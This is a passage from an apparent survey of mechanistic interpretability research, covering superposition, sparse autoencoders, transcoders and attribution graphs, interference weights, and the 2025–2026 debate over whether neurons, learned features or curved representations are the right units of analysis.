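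Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, a network gains nothing by representing more than m features, so it gives the m most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. If the features are active most of the time, the network finds the same solution as it would without the ReLU. As they become active less often, it represents more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones.

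Overlap causes *interference*: an active feature j adds (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ to the value that the network reads for feature i. This does harm only when feature j is active. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the loss by the number of active features:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ is the loss on inputs with k active features. With five features that are each active 5 percent of the time, 90 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each feature is active half the time, this falls to 16 percent. For sparse features, what matters most is how well the network handles one at a time.

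### The pentagon

In one experiment, the network had to fit five equally important features into two dimensions, with each feature active 5 percent of the time. It arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. If the directions have length one, neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the other pairs have cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose that feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0:

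| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with h | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Bias −0.2, directions 1.10 long | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Bias −0.45, directions 1.20 long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes all negative interference. A negative bias b reduces the positive interference, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. If their squared length is 1 − b, a feature at full strength still comes out as 1.

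A bias of −0.45 removes all interference, but it also turns a value of 0.5 into 0.28 and anything below 0.31 into 0. Averaged over all values of the active feature, the total squared error is 0.064 with no bias, 0.018 with a bias of −0.2 and 0.032 with a bias of −0.45. The low error at −0.2 agrees with the slight negative bias that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained networks. Representing two features perfectly and dropping the other three would give an average error of 0.2. Without the ReLU, the pentagon would have an error of 0.5, and shortening the directions could lower it only to 0.2, so a linear network does no better by overlapping five features than by dropping three.

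The pentagon works badly when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1 and there is no bias, the network outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. In the pentagon, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values that correspond to simple shapes, such as 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. Small changes in sparsity could make a network switch abruptly from one arrangement to another.

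These experiments show that superposition can occur and explain why sparse features favour it. They are weaker evidence of how features are arranged in a language model, where features differ in frequency and importance and often occur together. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes were probably at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in a similar model, more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that changing the weight decay changes the amount of superposition, so the amount depends on the training method as well as the data.

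### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, one may be able to recover those directions by searching for a set that makes such short sums possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is the known problem of sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) solves it approximately with a small network. For an activation vector a, it computes

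f = ReLU(Ea + c),
â = Df + d,

where E and D are learned matrices and c and d are learned constants. The list f has many more entries than a, and each entry is the activation of one learned feature. The matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the sum of the activations. Suppose a is the pentagon direction for feature 2, (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary that contains only the two coordinate axes reconstructs a with activations of 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalty of 1.26λ, while one that contains the direction itself needs a single activation of 1, for a penalty of λ.

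The penalty also makes activations too small. If one feature of true size 1 is present, training minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's activation is 0.9. Later designs use other penalties to reduce this shrinkage.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic, it split the layer into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applies the method to the residual stream, which has no neurons to start from. The learned directions scored higher on automated interpretability tests than those from alternative methods. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up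 to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses identified it as the bridge. This showed that a feature direction can control a large model's output when amplified beyond its normal range.

### From activations to computation

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains but not how the model computed it. Even if researchers train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, an input feature still affects an output feature through every neuron's nonlinear function, so the effect depends on which other input features are active.

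A *transcoder* has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's features can replace the MLP's neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one vector and writes to it along another, so virtual weights directly connect features in different layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xˡ for the stream at layer l and yˡ for the output of the original MLP there, the equations are

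aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ),
ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡaᵏ, for all layers k ≤ l.

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷˡ and yˡ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For a feature with activation a and writing vectors of total length w, the penalty is proportional to tanh(cwa), where c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a strongly active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one.

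Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders because each feature can write to many layers. When a model strengthens the same feature layer after layer, ordinary transcoders need a new feature at each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder had only features in the first layer. But if the original model does strengthen the feature in steps, the shorter circuit misrepresents how the model works.

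### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. Its replacement model gave the same top next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by choosing prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Matching on half is impressive with every MLP replaced, but too low to assume that the replacement explains the original on any given prompt.

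They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. At each MLP layer, they add the original output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP wrote (2, 1) and the transcoder predicts (1.5, 1.2), they add the constant (0.5, −0.2). They also fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the local model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

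With these values fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is then a sum of separate contributions, which become the connections of an *attribution graph*. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the added errors and the likeliest outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all paths from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a feature for "state" and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 5.5, and if its threshold is 2, its activation is 5.5. The error node has no incoming connections, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

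Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each connection and divide it by the total going into the same node. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths. If "Dallas" supplies 60 percent of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 50 percent of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 10 percent directly, its influence on "Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. In matrix form, with A now holding the shares, the influences are

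B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Keeping only the most influential parts of the graph typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. A person then reads text examples that activate each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups features that play the same role into *supernodes*.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it last, by intervening on that model. They change the activation of a supernode, often to the negative of its value, and add the resulting difference to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They hold attention patterns fixed and let later MLPs respond. Within the chosen range, the effects on other features automatically follow the graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore regard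 changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could find the state first and then its capital, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph from a transcoder with 30 million features, and found both routes operating together. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the capital-promoting features both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

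The researchers labeled and grouped the features before running the interventions. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step by swapping features. When "Oakland" replaced "Dallas" in the prompt, the graph contained "California" features. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still named Dallas, this is strong evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state, but it does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Some swaps with places that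 are not US states also worked but needed larger changes, which suggests that those representations fit the circuit less well.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even for these successes, the graphs describe only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic later released software for building such graphs on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the work.

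### What the graphs leave out

Treating attention patterns as fixed limits these graphs, as it limited path expansion. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally" but does not show that the earlier name matters because it follows "Aunt", which is why an induction head attends to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention patterns.

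In some prompts, the errors hide the computation being studied. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can determine the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model attempts an answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires already suspecting what to compare.

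### Doubts about the learned features

A transcoder can predict activations accurately but compute them differently from the original model. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders did not fix this and made errors in the size of the effects worse. One feature's calculated influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, so the graphs still have some predictive value. This result supports the main links in a graph more than its details. The researchers also tended to test groups of features together and to report the range of layers with the largest effect.

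The features learned depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split a feature for "city" into features for individual cities (*feature splitting*). A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs (*absorption*), so that the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand makes a graph readable, but the groups reflect a person's judgement.

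The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that large SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features when they differed just in random seed. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE finds the one correct set of units in a model. If each dictionary is a partial sample of a much larger set of real features, that would explain why SAEs select different features, but not why they divide the same concept differently.

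Automated interpretability scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model uses the feature to compute anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got scores similar to those for trained transformers, although a random network has learned nothing. The likely reason is that its activations still carry information about the input words, so an SAE can find features that respond to recognizable text. The Dallas swap is better evidence that the model uses its features, because it changed the answer as one would expect if the model were using the state to compute it.

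Researchers can mislabel a feature even when its meaning seems obvious. Ameisen and colleagues could check every possible input for two-digit addition, which is not possible for ordinary text. They found that a feature they had labeled as "sums ending in 5" was actually a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

SAEs have also done poorly on practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than methods based on SAE features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team also gave SAE research a lower priority. Other researchers found SAEs weak at classification and at steering a model's output. These tests involve concepts that researchers can already identify and label, which favors probes. Lindsey and colleagues defend learned features mainly as a way to find mechanisms that no one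 thought to look for.

The researchers' best example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before it. Suppressing "rabbit" there led the model to write a line that ended naturally in "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and they had not recorded their expectations in advance. Still, they would have had to suspect that the model planned rhymes before they could build a probe for them.

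### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Describing a circuit that works on all prompts would require reading the virtual weights between features directly, but superposition also affects these weights. In the pentagon, a component that reads along the direction of feature 1 also has a virtual weight of 0.31 from feature 2, even if the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding such *interference weights* was their main reason for studying single prompts.

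Ameisen and colleagues had tried to filter out interference by measuring which features are active together. They multiplied each virtual weight V from feature s to feature t by

average of aₛaₜ / average of aₜ,

which is zero if the two are never active on the same token. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many unrelated features down the list and left more connections that made sense. But it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, they are never active together, and the filter removes a connection that matters.

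In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified interference weights in a trained transformer by their effect on its predictions. Their model had one layer, 256 numbers per position and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

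The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The token before the "E" is "IN", and its largest direct virtual weight to any output raises the logit of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The weight links one token to another without a transcoder, so errors in the learned features can't explain it.

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove a weight, and it is negative if the weight does harm. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If a weight adds a to the logit of a single token with probability p, its effectiveness on that prediction is about

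½p(1 − p)a².

Adding 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0008. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 130 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths make its target very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved plausible endings in capital letters to the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

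The largest weights were helpful for some features but not others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, they went to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

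The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. That still left about 50 million weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the weights to roughly that number badly hurt performance.

A better filter would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A filter that kept only the weights supplying 90 percent of the total helpfulness would still keep about 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million. But this estimate comes from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

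Some researchers instead train models with sparse weights, meaning that most of the weights are zero. According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained transformers this way, which made the circuits easier to interpret but the models less capable. Drori repeated the experiment and found that some of these small, readable circuits did not match what the model computes.

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis for a compact description. The same network can look dense in one basis and sparse in another, as Nguyen found for modular multiplication. A language model might similarly use a few rules about languages or parts of speech that look like millions of separate connections when written out token by token.

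## The dispute over units: neurons, directions or curved surfaces, 2025–2026

Researchers had turned to learned features because they thought neurons were too polysemantic to study directly. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons with better tools, while others looked for units in the geometry of the activations or in the weights. The dispute is over two easily confused questions: whether people can describe what a unit does, and whether such descriptions explain how the model computes its answers.

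### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four versions, they used 300 sentence pairs to score how much each neuron or feature contributed to the logit difference between the two verb forms. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the others to their average values, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

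They calculated faithfulness as Mueller and colleagues did. Their completeness score is the share of the logit difference that remains after ablating only the circuit, so 0 is best.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are by using the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, which has no privileged basis. If a neuron writes along (1, −3, 2, 1), it changes all four coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates needs four parts where a circuit made of neurons needs one. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

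A better scoring method, *RelP*, closed the remaining gap to SAEs. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant that depends on the prompt. Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = xσ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88. RelP holds it at that value, so it credits x with 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the whole output. Multiplying x by the true gradient, 1.09, would credit it with 2.18. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison depends on one published set of SAEs for Llama, but Arora and colleagues found supporting results on two Gemma 2 models.

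They also repeated the study of state capitals that Lindsey and colleagues had done with a transcoder. Small sets of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer, so the result doesn't require a learned dictionary.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes small sets of neurons that control one model's behaviour, but these neurons often lack a clear meaning and instead play roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words. Subject–verb agreement is also an easy case, since the choice between two verb forms depends on one property of one noun. Arora and colleagues ablated only neurons in this test, so the 200-neuron result doesn't explain how attention carries the subject's number to the verb.

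### The cat and car neuron again

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their own best examples of polysemantic neurons, and that they can study most neurons as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata worked on the InceptionV1 circuits with Olah and is now at Goodfire, an AI startup.

One of those examples is neuron 4e:55, which in 2020 seemed to respond to cats and cars with no apparent property in common. Cammarata looked again and saw a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that round shapes inhibit it.

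This is good evidence that shape matters, but it does not show that shape is enough. A neuron that only combined cats with cars would not be expected to fire on a pool table. Researchers could test whether shape is enough with drawings of a plain V, as they tested the curve detectors with drawn curves. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. This is a weaker claim than calling it a V-shape neuron, because it leaves open whether the neuron also needs something else.

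Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If the network stored the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from that combination of neurons, but he says none do. In passages quoted by thezvi, he reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Some supposed dog neurons may therefore receive input about cars because they detect a shared pose.

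He then retrained the model with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones used one neuron for many kinds of car where larger ones used several. Under his earlier view of superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. The result therefore counts against superposition as the explanation for this model, if other people would judge the neurons the same way.

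### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

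Some units that seem to mix unrelated features turn out to represent a single feature once the researcher knows more. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded text and on some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr". A commenter on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a similar example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and so fails to recognize a direction that tracks entropy.

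But almost any two things have something in common, so a patient observer will often find a theme. One control would be to show judges a mix of examples from several neurons and see how often they still find one. Recursive generalization also explains only why two meanings share a neuron. If a later neuron depends on "diy" but not "iy", the weight connecting it to the shared neuron still mixes the two, which was the original objection to reading circuits from polysemantic neurons.

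### From 1.7 to 90 percent

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found very few interpretable neurons. The essay compares that result with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and Hindustan Times gives a newer figure for the older model:

| Year | Model | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | About 1.7% | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
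| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Roughly 90% | Neuron *poles* with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

Both results are for GPT-2 XL, so the difference must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main meaning can fail that test if the description doesn't predict how strongly it fires on each word. Sampling error matters much less, because with 500 neurons a result of 70 percent would typically be off by no more than about 4 points either way.

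The Qwen figure counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately because neurons in recent models multiply two inputs, one of which can make the result negative. If the first input is 2 and the second is −3, the activation is SiLU(2) × (−3) = −5.3, and the neuron writes the reverse of its usual vector. If a neuron fired positively on ships and negatively on recipes, Cammarata would count two poles with one job each, although the whole neuron has two jobs. If 90 percent of poles had one job and the two poles were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have one job at each pole.

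The share also depends on which weak activations count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses could be counted as a second job or as an offshoot of the first. In the Qwen audit, about 7 percent of poles had two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise. The figures suggest that researchers can describe much more than before, but the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not on the same scale.

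### The replies

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reactions collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he also thinks the post defines "a single meaning" too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

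Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. Researchers could name the main trigger for 90 percent of neurons and still explain almost nothing about how the network uses them.

Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one called the essay a major moment in scientific history. But according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI had been in talks to acquire Goodfire or partner with it, so the technical follow-up deserves more weight than the praise.

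### What the follow-up work measured

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the model's expert-neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's effect therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This partly justifies Cammarata's decision to put less weight on weak activations.

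Tigges and colleagues identified each neuron's functions by tracing which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers still found that some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious conclusion than the essay's title.

They also tested written descriptions in three ways:

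- A judge model used a description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what was repairable.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result sounds stronger than it is. If a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions, then among 100,000 passages the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also flags 4,995 where it doesn't. The simulation result is better evidence because the simulation tests whether the rest of the network can use the described activations in place of the real ones.

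In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to read the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to questions that look unrelated, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and another about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. However, the J-lens reads only what it can express as words, so it may miss other content in the same vector.

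Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable even when no single unit is dedicated to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found in practical tests that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering behaviour, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

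These findings concern MLP neurons. The residual stream has no neurons and has to carry more features than it has dimensions, so it could still have superposition even if every MLP neuron had one clear meaning.

### Why some quantities lie on curves

A neuron and an SAE feature each write along one direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that features correspond to directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects cases where a family of values forms a curve instead. Days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and years in history lie on a smooth curve. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of characters so far in a line of text also lies on a smooth curve.

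A model that continues text with a fixed line width needs the number of characters in the current line to predict line breaks. If it stored counts from 1 to 80 along one direction, a linear readout could score highest only at 1 or 80, so it could not single out 40. If it stored each count along its own perpendicular direction, a readout could single out any of them, but this would take 80 dimensions, and 40 would be no more similar to 41 than to 5.

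Now place the count n at an angle of 2n degrees on a circle. The dot product with the point for 40 is

cos(2(n − 40)°),

which is 1 at 40, 0.94 at 30 and 50, and lower further away. Two dimensions are enough to single out any count while keeping neighbours similar. Rotating the circle by 20 degrees adds 10 to every count, and a rotation is a linear map, so an attention head could use one to compare the current count with the width of the line. The lead of 40 over 41 is tiny, at 0.0006. A curve that bends through more dimensions can increase it, much as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

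### Steering along a curve

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is 51.4 degrees further on at (0.62, 0.78), and the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector twice to Monday gives (0.25, 1.56), which is outside the circle at 81 degrees, while Wednesday is at 103 degrees. Each further addition brings the angle closer to 116 degrees but never past it, so the result never reaches Thursday, at 154 degrees. Rotating by 51.4 degrees each time reaches every day in order and returns to Monday after seven steps.

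Steering in a straight line between two days has a different problem, which is that the vector leaves the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it has shrunk to 22 percent of its normal length and lies near the centre, where there is no day. An experimenter might conclude that the representation has little effect, when the intervention has moved the vector somewhere the model never uses. Steering along the circle takes the vector through Tuesday and Wednesday at full length. If the model's answers also pass through those days, this shows that the model uses the order of the days, which steering with a direction for a single day cannot show.

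The forum post *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) on this kind of steering, and presents curves as a generalization of the linear hypothesis. That seems right, because two directions are enough to describe any point on the circle, and the curve also specifies which combinations of them occur and in what order. Each of InceptionV1's ten curve detectors is a direction, and together they sample a loop of orientations. An SAE could similarly cover the character count with many features that each fire over a short range. Even if the description of each feature were correct, a person reading them one at a time could miss the rotation that performs the computation.

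A smooth curve in the activations is weak evidence by itself that the model uses the curve, since similar inputs often produce similar activations anyway. The best evidence comes from intervening on the activations and from knowing the algorithm the model runs, as with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers and the circles in the modular addition network.

### Units in the weights

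Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights rather than in the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose papers Goodfire published in June 2025 and May 2026, split each weight matrix into a sum of *rank-one* parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u. A matrix can be split into such parts in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input can be the sum of two parts that use the ordinary axes, or of two that use the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs one part in the first split but both parts in the second. The method favors the split in which each input needs the fewest parts.

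*Stochastic parameter decomposition* is a version that Lee Sharkey of Goodfire discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* as a response to the limitations of SAEs. It estimates how important each part is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1, and multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same and penalizes high values of g. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The randomness exposes parts that only seem unimportant. If one writes 5 and another writes −5, removing both changes nothing, but shrinking them by different amounts does.

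Researchers then have to group the parts into mechanisms, and the groups depend on which similarity measure they use. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner expected a measure based on output gradients to work best, but grouping parts that are important on the same inputs worked better. The method's main limitation for now is scale. The language model in his experiment had 67 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as the one Tigges and colleagues studied.

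OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) are trained so that most of their weights are zero. If only 10 of a neuron's 1,000 incoming weights are nonzero, a person can list all its inputs. But researchers have to train a new model, so the resulting explanation doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary model that does the same task. This limitation adds to the loss of capability and the misleading circuits that Turner and colleagues had noted.

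### From descriptions to computations

Nanda's main worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is about how neurons act in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In a simple version, a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 for pointed objects and b is 1 for socks, so it fires only when both are present. Correct descriptions of a and b individually would leave out this combined effect.

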